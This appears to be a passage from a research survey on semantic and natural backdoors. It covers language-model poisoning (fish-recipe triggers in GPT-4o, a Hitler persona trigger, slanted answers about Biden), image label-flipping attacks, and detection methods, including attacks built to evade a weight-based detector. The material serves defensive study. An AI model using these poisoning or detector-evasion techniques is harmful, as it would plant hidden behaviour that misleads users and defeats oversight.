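One dataset contained 90 questions with answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. The added instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". At test time, the models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when the prompt included this instruction, and hardly ever did without it. All the test prompts also asked for the same unusual answer format as the 90 training questions. However, the models also gave Hitler's name at substantial rates when the instruction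 was "Never adopt any unexpected characters", and in response to some unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original instruction.

A model that had learned the instruction's meaning should respond differently to the opposite instruction. These models may instead have responded to shared words, or to the general subject of unexpected characters. Results varied widely between training runs. With the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never called themselves Hitler, while others did so up to 90% of the time. When Dubiński and colleagues used a different instruction in training, only prompts very close to it triggered the backdoor.

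Other backdoors are narrower than their makers expect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* used the trigger "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and tested 42 phrases of ten kinds. The model had learned something more specific than a general pattern such as any technical authority followed by a section number. The experimenters had expected a general pattern because it should be easier to store than the exact words. A defender therefore can't assume that a backdoor will respond to everything with a similar structure or meaning.

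### A trigger that no example names

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on a trigger that appeared only as a pattern in the data. They generated 3,000 recipes for fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous. No phrase or instruction marked the poisonous recipes, so the models could learn the link between fish and poison only from the examples.

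The test questions were unrelated to recipes, and each came in an ordinary version and one connected with fish or the sea. After training on 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests from someone bored on a fishing trip, but to none from someone bored on a road trip. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, compared with zero when the question left out the industry.

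This is stronger evidence than the duck phrases that the model learned a meaning. The model generalised the pattern from fish recipes to questions about the sea, where the harmful behaviour took a different form. The road trip question is also a good control because it differs from the fishing trip question by only one word. The trigger is natural in the strict sense, since nobody had to add anything to the question.

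The rates are much lower than the 44.5% that Yan and colleagues achieved for Biden, probably because Yan's model was trained on slanted answers to the same kind of question it was tested on. An attacker who used recipes would also have little control over the model's answers. But the backdoor would be hard to notice, since the models gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. GPT-4o also did as well as before on a standard test of truthfulness.

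### Detection in text models

A developer can look for the poisoned examples before training. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of every answer in the training data and removed those with low scores. Many slanted answers scored badly because they no longer fitted their questions well once the virtual prompt had been deleted. Filtering cut the poisoned share in the attack on Biden from 1% to 0.15%, or about 14 examples, and the resulting model was roughly as positive about him as a clean one.

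The filter discarded most of the data, leaving only about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples. It also weakened the backdoor less when the attacker wanted positive answers about Biden. In that case, the poisoned share rose slightly, to 1.14%, because the filter removed about 80% of the flattering answers but 82% of the clean data. A simpler defence, which added to every question a request for accurate and unbiased answers, had almost no effect on Alpaca's political slant. In OpenAI's GPT-3.5, it cut negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, compared with 0.5% for a clean model.

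Examining poisoned data on its own can also mislead. Michael's 600 old bird names produced a strong backdoor when mixed with clean examples, but a team that trained a model only on those names would see little effect and might consider them safe.

If the model is already trained, the defender can try to remove the backdoor or suppress its effects. Das and colleagues tested one defence of each kind. CROW trains the suspect model further so that its internal values change more smoothly from layer to layer. It had little effect on virtual prompt injection with negative answers and substantially lowered the models' exam scores. CleanGen replaces words to which the suspect model gives a much higher probability than a clean model does. It brought the answers closer to normal without harming exam scores.

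CleanGen needs enough memory for two models. Das and colleagues tested it under ideal conditions, with the model the attacker had started from as the clean model. A defender who has that model could use it instead, unless they need a skill that only the fine-tuned version has. CROW sometimes overcorrected. When the attacker had tried to make the answers more positive, removing the backdoor could leave the model more negative than it was originally.

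#### Looking inside the model

Filtering requests is unlikely to stop a topic trigger, because the request looks ordinary. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) makes this point and instead looks for the parts of the model that encode the backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) presents a detector that flags individual inputs and tests it on language models with a simple trigger, a complex contextual trigger and a backdoor designed to escape detection. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, every detector scored above 0.94 once the model had learned the simple trigger well. On a harder backdoor, two detectors that look for unusual internal activations did little better than chance, while the new detector was almost perfect. Catching a simple trigger is therefore weak evidence that a detector will catch a complicated one.

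Another approach is to compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses this to find a trigger without running the suspect model. The method scores every token in the vocabulary, a token being a word or part of a word. For one weight matrix, the calculation is

$$\sigma(k) = \left\| \Delta W\, x[k] \right\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

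Here $\Delta W$ is the change in the matrix, and $x[k]$ is the original model's representation of token $k$ at the input to that layer. A large $\sigma(k)$ means fine-tuning has greatly changed how the layer processes the token. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so Khilar subtracts the token's average score across clean fine-tuned models, $\mu(k)$, and divides by the standard deviation of those scores, $s(k)$. The method returns the token with the highest result across the early layers.

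The method named part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. But every trigger in the study was a fixed phrase, and naming a near-synonym counted as a failure, so the results don't cover triggers based on topics or meanings. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which also compares models before and after fine-tuning, includes a backdoor in which a fixed code triggers answers that mention whales, so the topic is in the output rather than the trigger.

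Khilar's method might work for a name. If the trigger were "Ed Wood", it could return "Wood" but would discard "Ed", because it ignores tokens of fewer than three letters. A topic such as the sea would be harder to find, because "boat", "harbour" and "fishing" might each change a little without any of them standing out. A model may also recognise a topic only after combining several words, which could happen in later layers than the method normally reads.

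Fixed phrases can also be hard to find. Khilar simulated an attacker who knows the detection method and adds a penalty to the training loss for any large change in how the early layers process the trigger. The method failed on all eight models, and the backdoor still worked every time.

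## Attacks that change only the labels, and checks on the labels

The attackers in the text experiments wrote or edited training examples, but an attacker who works as an annotator controls only the labels, because the client supplies genuine photographs. In *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) give the example of ImageNet, which has more than 14 million pictures that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled by hand. Paid labelling always contains some honest mistakes, so a group of malicious workers could pass off false labels as mistakes. Labels alone are enough to plant a backdoor for green cars, and the trigger feature doesn't need to have a name.

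### Features that a formula selects

In principle, an attacker could relabel every photograph taken on a cloudy day. Rong, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*, use this as an illustration, but in their experiments a scoring function chose the pictures. For CIFAR-10, the function looks only at a square of three by three pixels in the bottom right corner. It multiplies each pixel value by a random weight and adds up the results over the three colour channels:

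$$g(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} K_{jk}\, x_{c,j,k}$$

Here $x_{c,j,k}$ is the brightness of colour $c$ at position $(j,k)$ in the square, and $K_{jk}$ is the weight for that position. The attacker ranks the training pictures by score and labels the top 5% as frogs. A picture scores high when its corner has a certain balance of light and dark, which a person would be unlikely to notice or be able to describe.

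The function is simple so that a network will easily learn it as a shortcut. The attacker sets the cut-off so that they have exactly enough label changes for the pictures above it, which leaves no correctly labelled counterexamples there. The relabelled pictures came from all the other classes in roughly similar numbers, so the attack has no single victim class. It still meets both conditions in Sun and colleagues' definition, although nine corner pixels would not usually be called semantic.

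Rong and colleagues measured a natural success rate on unedited test pictures that already score above the cut-off. They also measured a manual success rate, for which the attacker takes pictures that score below the cut-off and changes the corner slightly to raise the score.

| Data and network | Natural success | Manual success |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected network | 61.1% | 76.6% |
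| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 89.9% | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 62.7% | 39.1% |

Only the natural rate measures a semantic backdoor in the strict sense. The manual rate depends on edited inputs, so it measures a patch backdoor that the attacker planted without changing the training images. When the experimenters adjusted the weights so that smaller edits would work, the manual rate rose but the natural rate fell.

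A trigger this common also lowers accuracy. About 450 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures don't show frogs but would score above the cut-off. If the model classifies 89.9% of them as frogs, its accuracy falls by up to four percentage points, compared with a fraction of a point for a feature as rare as green paint.

Two other label-only attacks need fewer wrong labels, but their success rates were measured on edited inputs. Jha and colleagues first trained models with an ordinary patch backdoor. They then searched for wrong labels on clean pictures that would change a new model in similar ways during training. Changing 1,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels gave a success rate of 99.4%, but the attacker had to add the trigger, a faint wave pattern, to each test picture.

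Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, trained an image generator to find a natural variation that is easy to recognise and unrelated to the picture's class. They then relabelled the real pictures that showed it most strongly. On CIFAR-10, changing 45 labels (0.1% of those outside the target class) gave a success rate of 98.5%. However, the generator had altered the test pictures to show the variation. Unedited pictures might show it more weakly, so the success rate on them could be much lower.

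### Poisoning a subpopulation

In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) tested their attack only on unedited inputs. They defined the group under attack either by existing annotations, such as the age and race of people in photographs, or by clustering. For the clustering, they reduced a trained network's last-layer values to ten numbers per example and sorted the examples into 100 clusters.

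The attacker leaves the original training data alone and adds new examples from the chosen group, all with the same wrong label. If the group has $m$ training examples and the attacker adds $\alpha m$, the share of wrong labels within the group is

$$r = \frac{\alpha m}{m + \alpha m} = \frac{\alpha}{1 + \alpha}$$

Values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for $\alpha$ therefore make a third, a half and two thirds of the group's labels wrong. The table shows how much the error rate rose, in percentage points, averaged over the five worst-affected clusters. The last column gives the rise outside the attacked group when half of the group's labels were wrong.

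| Task and network | A third wrong | Half wrong | Two thirds wrong | Outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 16.3 | 32.7 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 29.4 | 61.6 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| Gender from faces, large | 24.4 | 38.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| Film reviews, large | 3.5 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 0.5 |

The damage is mostly confined to the group, and it begins well before most of the group's labels are wrong. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the attacker had to add only about 180 pictures to match the number already in a typical group.

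These results, however, are for the most vulnerable groups. With 100 clusters, CIFAR-10's test set has only about 100 pictures per cluster, so choosing the five worst results partly selects for chance variation. The figures count every new error, whether or not the model gave the attacker's label. The attacker also benefited from knowing the type of network. When the clusters came from a different type, the large CIFAR-10 network's error rose by 15.7 points instead of 61.6.

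The attack did less damage to groups defined by features that people can name. On a smaller face network, with two thirds of the labels wrong, the five worst-affected groups defined by age and race lost an average of 19.2 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 33.5 for clusters. The largest loss was for people over 60 in a category that includes Latino and Middle Eastern faces, where accuracy fell from 100% to 60%. These round figures suggest that the test set had very few such photographs. Still, the experiment shows that an attacker can concentrate a model's errors on a minority while hardly changing its overall accuracy.

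#### Why automatic defences have limits

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learners can't be defended automatically. Their theorem assumes two classes, data that falls into $k$ separate groups, and a learner that labels each group using only the examples in that group. For any training set of $n$ examples, an attacker can then add at most $n/k$ examples so that the learner recovers its original model less than half the time.

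If $n$ examples are divided into $k$ groups, the smallest group has at most $n/k$ examples. If the attacker adds an equal number of examples to that group with the opposite label, the two labels are equally common there and the learner cannot distinguish the genuine examples from the added ones. With 50,000 examples in 100 groups, the attacker needs to add at most 500. With 5,000 groups, ten are enough, so a more varied dataset is easier to attack.

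Real networks don't fit the assumption perfectly, because what they learn from one group affects how they treat others. Even when two thirds of a group's labels were wrong, no group's accuracy fell to zero. More importantly, the theorem covers only defences that work without human judgement. A person can see that a photograph of a dog has been wrongly labelled "cat" without counting how other photographs are labelled.

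### Looking at the pictures

Every poisoned example in a relabelling attack has a visibly wrong label, such as "cat" on a picture of a pointy-eared dog. These errors are the defender's clearest opportunity to detect the attack, but someone has to look at the mislabelled pictures to notice them.

Suppose 30 of 50,000 labels are wrong and an auditor checks 1,000 at random. Each wrong label has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample. The chance of finding at least one is about

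$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1000}{50000}\right)^{30} = 1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 45\%$$

The auditor would need to check about 4,750 labels to raise this to 95%. If they knew the target class was "frog", 1,000 checks among the roughly 5,000 frog labels would almost certainly be enough, but auditors don't usually know the target class. Spreading the checks evenly over ten classes gives the same 45% as before.

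The same calculation shows how exposed the other attacks are:

| Attack on 50,000 training pictures | Wrong labels | Expected in a sample of 1,000 | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled green cars (illustrative) | 30 | 0.6 | 45% |
| Xu and colleagues, smallest attack | 45 | 0.9 | 60% |
| Jha and colleagues | 1,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% |
| Rong and colleagues | About 2,250 | 45 | Over 99.9% |

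An auditor can find a wrong label without recognising an attack. One green car labelled "frog" looks like a mistake, and the auditor would have to search for other green cars to see the pattern. With the corner-pixel attack, the auditor would find dozens of errors but probably no common feature, though that many errors would still be a good reason to reject the labels.

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, support searching outwards from a confirmed case. Their method compares each training picture with a small set of examples that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned, and even a handful of known poisons helped considerably. But they tested it on altered pictures with correct labels, so it is uncertain how well it would work on relabelled cars.

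#### How reliable the checkers are

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, hired 48 professional annotators to look for poisoned examples. Each received 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. When the attack changed only labels, annotators caught 91.67% of the wrong ones. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean examples in the study. Only three annotators checked the label-only dataset. The pictures were 32 pixels wide, so the rates could be quite different for sharp photographs.

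If these rates applied to a full check of 50,000 labels, the annotators would catch about 27 of the 30 wrong ones and flag about 4,560 correct ones. A second opinion could clear most of the false alarms. The three missed labels might not matter much, because the other 27 green cars would then be correctly labelled counterexamples.

A company can also have several people label every picture and take the majority answer. Suppose 10% of the workers are malicious and each picture goes to three workers at random. The chance that at least two of them are malicious is

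$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 2.8\%$$

The attackers would then control the labels of fewer than 3% of the green cars. Having three workers label each car triples the cost of labelling, and it doesn't help if a single dishonest contractor employs all three.

It takes less work to verify a small set of labels and use it to guide training. MW-Net, one such method, gives less weight to training examples that conflict with the trusted set. In a test by Zeng and colleagues with 20% of the labels flipped at random, using 100 trusted pictures raised accuracy from 70.0% to 91.2%. When 20 of the trusted labels were wrong, accuracy was only 81.8%. The trusted set may also lack examples of a rare trigger. If only 30 of 50,000 pictures show green cars, a random set of 100 will seldom include one, so the model can't learn much about green cars from it.

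### Automatic searches for wrong labels

Software can suggest which labels a person should check. Confident learning, the method behind the tool CleanLab, trains a model on part of the data and flags labels in the rest to which the model assigns a low probability. This works well for scattered mistakes, but the wrong labels in a backdoor attack are consistent. If the training data has 100 pointy-eared dogs labelled as cats and the software holds back a tenth of the data, about 90 of those dogs remain for training. The model can learn from them to classify pointy-eared dogs as cats. It will then predict "cat" for the other ten as well, so the software won't flag their labels.

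Xu and colleagues found that CleanLab's model was at least as confident in many of their attack's wrong labels as in correct ones. Five training methods meant to tolerate noisy labels didn't stop the attack either, probably for the same reason, since they are designed for random errors.

Another check compares each label with those of similar pictures. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, write the share of a picture's $k$ nearest neighbours that disagree with its label as

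$$d(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}\left[\tilde{y}_j \neq \tilde{y}_i\right]$$

where $\tilde{y}_i$ is the given label of picture $i$ and $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is its set of neighbours. They tested the check on the attack that Jha and colleagues devised, with 1,500 wrong labels chosen to make the model classify dogs with the trigger as cats. The result depended on how they measured similarity:

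| Source of the similarity measure | Chance that a wrong label scores as more suspicious than a correct one |
|---|---|
| Model trained on the poisoned labels | 54.6% |
| DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels | 96.7% |
| Same type of model as the first, trained on correct labels | 99.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. A model that has learned the wrong labels places the mislabelled pictures near their new class, so they no longer look out of place. Neighbour checks therefore do poorly with the suspect model's own measure of similarity, but they do well with an independent one. This difference helps to reconcile the result with Han and colleagues, who write that neighbour checks offer no advantage when an attacker manipulates labels.

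Dey and Islam got better protection by comparing each picture's DINOv2 representation with the average representation of each class, then deleting pictures that matched another class much better than the one they were labeled with. After retraining, the attack's success rate fell from 94.7% to 24.3% for dogs classified as cats, and from 99.7% to 0.2% for trucks classified as deer. This check deleted about 6% of the training data. SPECTRE, which flags outliers in the poisoned model's internal values, deleted 20% and left success rates of 51.3% and 1.0%.

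The training pictures in this study were unedited, so auditing their labels was the same task as it would be with a semantic backdoor. The success rates, however, come from test pictures with an added wave pattern. The wrong labels may also have been easier to find than wrong labels on green cars would be, because green cars resemble one another. If the 20 nearest neighbours of a green car are mostly other green cars, all labelled "frog", its own label will look correct. Dey and Islam note that wrong labels close together can keep one another from being detected in this way. Checking 200 neighbours would help, because no more than 29 of them could be the other relabelled cars.

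Some pictures also look enough like the target class for a wrong label to pass a check. In CIFAR-10, 265 dogs could be relabelled as cats and still have the same label as at least half of their neighbours, but no truck could be relabelled as a deer in this way. An attacker who knows which check the defender uses can choose such pictures deliberately. When an attacker did this with dogs, the comparison with class averages found only 1.4% of the wrong labels, while the cruder neighbour check found 58.5%.

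### Outlier methods on unedited inputs

Few of the standard defences have been tested on attacks that leave the test inputs unedited. Jagielski and colleagues tried four of them on their subpopulation attack. Two of these, activation clustering and spectral signatures, look for outliers in a trained network's internal values. Activation clustering splits the examples with each label into two clusters and treats an unusually small cluster as suspicious. If green cars were labelled "frog", it might separate them from the real frogs. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the internal values of a class vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it.

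The table shows results for the worst-affected cluster in each task. "Damage" is the rise in that cluster's error rate, in percentage points, measured before and after the defence.

| Defence and task | Wrong labels found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, faces | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 | 18.8 |
| Spectral signatures, faces | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 | 29.0 |
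| Activation clustering, film reviews | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Spectral signatures, film reviews | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 | 51.7 |

On film reviews, spectral signatures did no better than deleting 15% of the data at random. Activation clustering found every wrong label in the face data, but it also removed so many correct examples that the group hardly benefited. A defender could have kept the correctly labelled photographs by having people check the flagged ones instead of deleting them, but that would have meant inspecting a quarter of the dataset.

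The other two defences, TRIM and SEVER, repeatedly train a model, remove suspicious examples and train again. TRIM removes the examples with the highest loss, while SEVER removes those that pull the model's parameters in unusual directions. Jagielski and colleagues told both methods exactly how many examples the attacker had added, which a real defender wouldn't know. With two thirds of each group's labels wrong, the damage in four groups of faces was:

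| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM repaired the first group completely but had no effect on the fourth. It can even do harm, because once a model has learned the attacker's label for a group, the correctly labelled examples have a high loss, so TRIM removes them and keeps the mislabelled ones. If an attacker relabels every green car, the group has no correct examples left, which would make this failure more likely.

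Zeng and colleagues tested five other automatic methods on a dataset where an attacker had relabelled unedited pictures as a target class. Each method had to select 100 clean pictures from that class. A random selection would be 83.3% correct. The two best methods, which measure how far a picture lies from the centre of its class, reached 92% and 93.3%, but the other three did worse than random. One of these treats a low loss early in training as a sign of poisoning, because networks usually learn patch backdoors quickly. But networks can be slower to learn wrong labels on ordinary pictures, in which case the method classifies those pictures as clean.

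## Trigger features that nobody planted

A model can classify green cars as frogs even if nobody has attacked it. If most of the green pictures in its training data show frogs, it may learn the colour as a shortcut and apply it to cars. A semantic backdoor would produce the same mistake. Researchers call these accidental triggers natural backdoors, but disagree about whether the word "backdoor" fits.

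### Searching clean models for triggers

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, downloaded 56 models that other people had trained normally: 40 image classifiers, 14 text models and two models that analysed software. They searched these models for existing triggers of the same forms as those used in 20 published backdoor attacks.

For a patch, the search uses a function that replaces part of a picture $x$:

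$$g(x) = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot \delta$$

The mask $m$ determines which pixels to replace, $\delta$ supplies the new values, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The model itself stays fixed. The search adjusts only $m$ and $\delta$, to make the following sum as small as possible on average:

$$\mathcal{L}\left(f(g(x)), t\right) + \lambda k \left[\frac{\Phi(g(x), x)}{\beta}\right]^b$$

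The first term falls as the model $f$ becomes more likely to give the target label $t$. The second is a penalty that grows steeply as $\Phi$, the size of the change, approaches a limit $\beta$. The constants $\lambda$, $k$ and $b$ set the penalty's strength. For a patch, $\Phi$ is the number of pixels replaced. For triggers that alter the whole picture, such as a colour filter, Tao and colleagues used a different function $g$ and other measures of change.

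They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted triggers, found at most 65. In one ImageNet model, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, covering 0.9% of the picture, made the model assign the target label to 93.8% of 50,000 test pictures. The table shows average success rates for some of the triggers on 20 CIFAR-10 models, using the best result for each model.

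| Trigger | Average success |
|---|---|
| Half of a picture from another class | 99.95% |
| Change of style, such as sunrise colours | 89.8% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Colour filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% |

The highest figure is the least worrying, because "aeroplane" isn't clearly a wrong answer when half of a car picture shows an aeroplane. Tao and colleagues call this result unsurprising.

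They think the training data is the main cause, because triggers they built using three CIFAR-10 models also worked on five others that had different designs but were trained on the same dataset. In most cases, the triggers worked on these models more than 70% of the time.

None of these image triggers is strictly semantic, because someone has to edit the picture. The text trigger "tomatoes" comes closer, because a film reviewer might use the word innocently, perhaps when mentioning the website Rotten Tomatoes. Adding it flipped a model's verdict on 90% of test reviews, but the experimenters had inserted the word into those reviews themselves.

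Natural triggers looked weaker in a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, which Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. The programme's testers searched for patches that would fool traffic-sign classifiers, both clean and poisoned. In the poisoned classifiers, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trigger. Otherwise, no small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, whereas the planted triggers almost always worked. Many of these classifiers were trained to resist adversarial examples, which may explain part of the difference from Tao and colleagues' results.

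### A football pitch on a military base

Reese and colleagues also give an example that needs no editing. Suppose a model sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have football pitches and military bases seldom do, so the model may learn to classify anything with a pitch as a school. An army that knew this could hide a base from the model by building a pitch on it. The pitch would be a natural trigger feature, and the training labels would all be correct.

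To find such weaknesses, Reese and colleagues propose measuring how much one attribute of a scene changes the error rate within a class:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[M \mid do(Z = z),\, Y = y\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[M \mid do(Z = z'),\, Y = y\right]$$

Here $M$ is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right, $Y$ is the true class and $Z$ is the attribute. The notation $do(Z=z)$ means setting the attribute to $z$, rather than selecting photographs that already have it. If a model misclassified 60% of bases with a pitch added and 10% without one, the effect would be 50 percentage points.

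Reese and colleagues tried the measure on a satellite-image classifier, using attributes such as cloud cover and time of day instead of pitches. The error rate for military facilities differed between pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and the rest, with a z-score of −14.3. Chance alone would hardly ever produce a score so far from zero, but the score doesn't give the size of the difference or establish that the hour caused it. They compared existing pictures instead of photographing the same bases at different times. They also assumed that the attributes were independent, but pictures from one hour may come disproportionately from one region. In addition, the measure counts errors of every kind, while a backdoor produces one particular wrong label.

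### Why the data can't reveal intent

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, no method can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the "cat" labels. Models trained on these pictures became more likely to classify other things as cats when a hat was added. But a dataset that nobody had tampered with could also contain many cats in hats. They found a similar effect in an ordinary ImageNet model, where adding a small tennis ball to a picture could change the model's prediction to "tennis ball".

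Two identical datasets could both show cats in hats, one because an attacker arranged it and the other because the cats' owners did. A detector that uses only the dataset must classify both the same way, so it will be wrong about one of them. Doing better requires an assumption about what attacks or honest data look like. Some defences assume that a trigger is small, and others that poisoned pictures form a separate cluster in the network's internal values. An attacker who knows the assumption can choose a trigger that violates it.

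The argument applies only partly to relabelled green cars. Unlike the cats in hats, they have wrong labels, which people can spot using knowledge from outside the dataset. But people can't tell from the wrong labels alone whether an attacker or a careless annotator supplied them.

### Is the backdoor the strongest feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average output on pictures with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ other pictures with that feature were in its training data. The output is a margin: the model's score for the picture's given label minus its highest score for any other label. The strength of the feature is the effect of adding one more example:

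$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

If $p$ training pictures carry the trigger $\phi_p$, the assumption is that

$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge \delta + s_\phi(\alpha p)$$

for every other feature $\phi$ that exactly $p$ pictures share. Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the dataset used to train each trial model, and $\delta$ is a positive number.

One would expect this because a successful backdoor has to change the model a great deal. The model seldom gives the attacker's label when trained on no poisoned pictures and usually gives it when trained on all $p$ of them, so the output must rise quickly somewhere in between, though not necessarily at $\alpha p$. In one test with 2,500 patched pictures, models trained on half the data had already learned the trigger, and further examples made no difference. The measured strength was close to zero until Khaddaj and colleagues reduced the fraction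 of data used for training to 30%.

Their detector first trains 100,000 small networks on random parts of CIFAR-10. From the results, it estimates how much each training picture raises the output on every other picture. It then searches for groups of pictures that strongly raise one another's outputs, trying ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. Pictures that appear in many of these groups get high scores, and the defender usually deletes the top-scoring 10% and retrains. Against eight attacks with added patterns, this cut success rates from between 16% and 99% to less than 4%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

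#### A trigger in 30 pictures

The smallest of those attacks poisoned 1.5% of the data, or 750 pictures, which is 25 times the number of green cars in CIFAR-10. The assumption could still hold for 30 relabelled cars. A model that has never seen a green car labelled "frog" will probably be confident in classifying one as a car. The margin for "frog" therefore starts very low, and the relabelled pictures have to raise it a long way. Thirty white cars labelled "car" would have much less effect, because the model already learns the right answer from thousands of other cars.

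The 100,000 trial networks would also be enough to measure the effect. Each trains on a random half of the data, which contains about 15 of the 30 green cars. For any one green car, about 50,000 networks train without it, and roughly 7,200 of those train on exactly 15 of the others.

The assumption could fail in two ways. First, if a network needs only five green cars to learn the attacker's label, its output will level off well before the fifteenth, as it did in the test with 2,500 patches. Second, a feature unrelated to the attack may be just as strong as the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare breed of dog as an example of a strong feature, since a few more pictures of the breed quickly improve a model's accuracy on it. A large dataset may have hundreds of distinctive groups of about 30 pictures, and the assumption is false if even one is as strong as the green cars. Fewer natural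 groups can match a trigger that appears in 750 pictures, because a group of that size is usually more varied and each new picture adds less.

Deleting 10% of the dataset would be crude even if the green cars did rank near the top. At most 30 of the 5,000 deleted pictures would be green cars, and the rest would probably include many of the unusual pictures that are most useful for training. Having a person inspect the highest-scoring groups would make more sense. Nobody has yet reported where a group of 30 relabelled pictures would rank.

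### Jeans, chairs and chain-link fences

In their 2022 study, Wenger and colleagues relabelled existing photographs instead of taking new ones. To find everyday objects that could serve as triggers, they built a graph of the objects in ImageNet and in Open Images, another large collection. A line joins two objects that appear together, and its weight is the number of photographs they share. A good trigger is an object that shares many photographs with each of many other objects. In Open Images, jeans appear with guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and horses. In ImageNet, chain-link fences appear with tigers, cougars and pickup trucks.

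The method then keeps only classes that rarely appear together, because otherwise a model might link the attacker's label to an object from one of those classes instead of to the jeans.

Wenger and colleagues tested this on sets of about ten classes, with a fifth of the training data relabelled. The table gives average results for Open Images.

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Trigger pictures given the target label |
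|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 79% | 0% |
| Relabelled, without separating the classes | 58% | 63% |
| Relabelled, with the classes separated | 72% | 68% |

The "natural" in the title *Natural Backdoor Datasets* refers to the photographs. The backdoors are planted, because the trigger objects never led a model to give the target label when the labels were correct. These objects also aren't rare, since each class needed at least 50 pictures with the trigger. The seven-point loss of clean accuracy might reveal the attack. Wenger and colleagues excluded triggers such as hands and eyes because they would often activate the backdoor by accident.

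Four standard defences did poorly. The best of them, spectral signatures, found 65% of the relabelled pictures, but removing the pictures it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4% on average.

### Does a backdoor need an attacker?

Tao and colleagues define a backdoor by how the model behaves, regardless of how the backdoor got there. In their definition, a model has a backdoor vulnerability if it is generally accurate but some consistent change to its inputs reliably produces a chosen wrong answer, while a person would still classify the changed inputs correctly. They compare such a vulnerability to a security hole in ordinary software, which is equally dangerous whether a programmer introduced it deliberately or by mistake.

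Under this definition, anyone with the model can test for a backdoor, at least approximately. But the definition is too broad. If all 56 ordinary models have backdoors, a buyer can't judge a supplier's honesty by whether its model has one. The definition also requires a judgement about what a person would see, which Tao and colleagues replace with a limit on the size of the change.

Others define a backdoor by its origin. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerability" for an accidental trigger because "trojan", their usual word for a backdoor, implies that someone intended it, though their chapter on language models uses "natural trojans". *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), a study of models that analyse computer programs, uses "backdoor" for both intentional and accidental cases, but distinguishes backdoors that attackers implant from those that models learn from clean but biased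 data.

Whether a trigger was planted matters because an attacker who planted one may have planted others. But Reese and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether a network consistently misclassifies one kind of input because of a backdoor or just bad training.

Under the behavioural definition, someone who discovers that a model classifies green cars as frogs can repair it without knowing who was responsible. They would test the model on new green cars and other green vehicles, add correctly labelled examples to the training data, retrain it and test it again. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) also treats both planted backdoors and accidental correlations as faults to correct.

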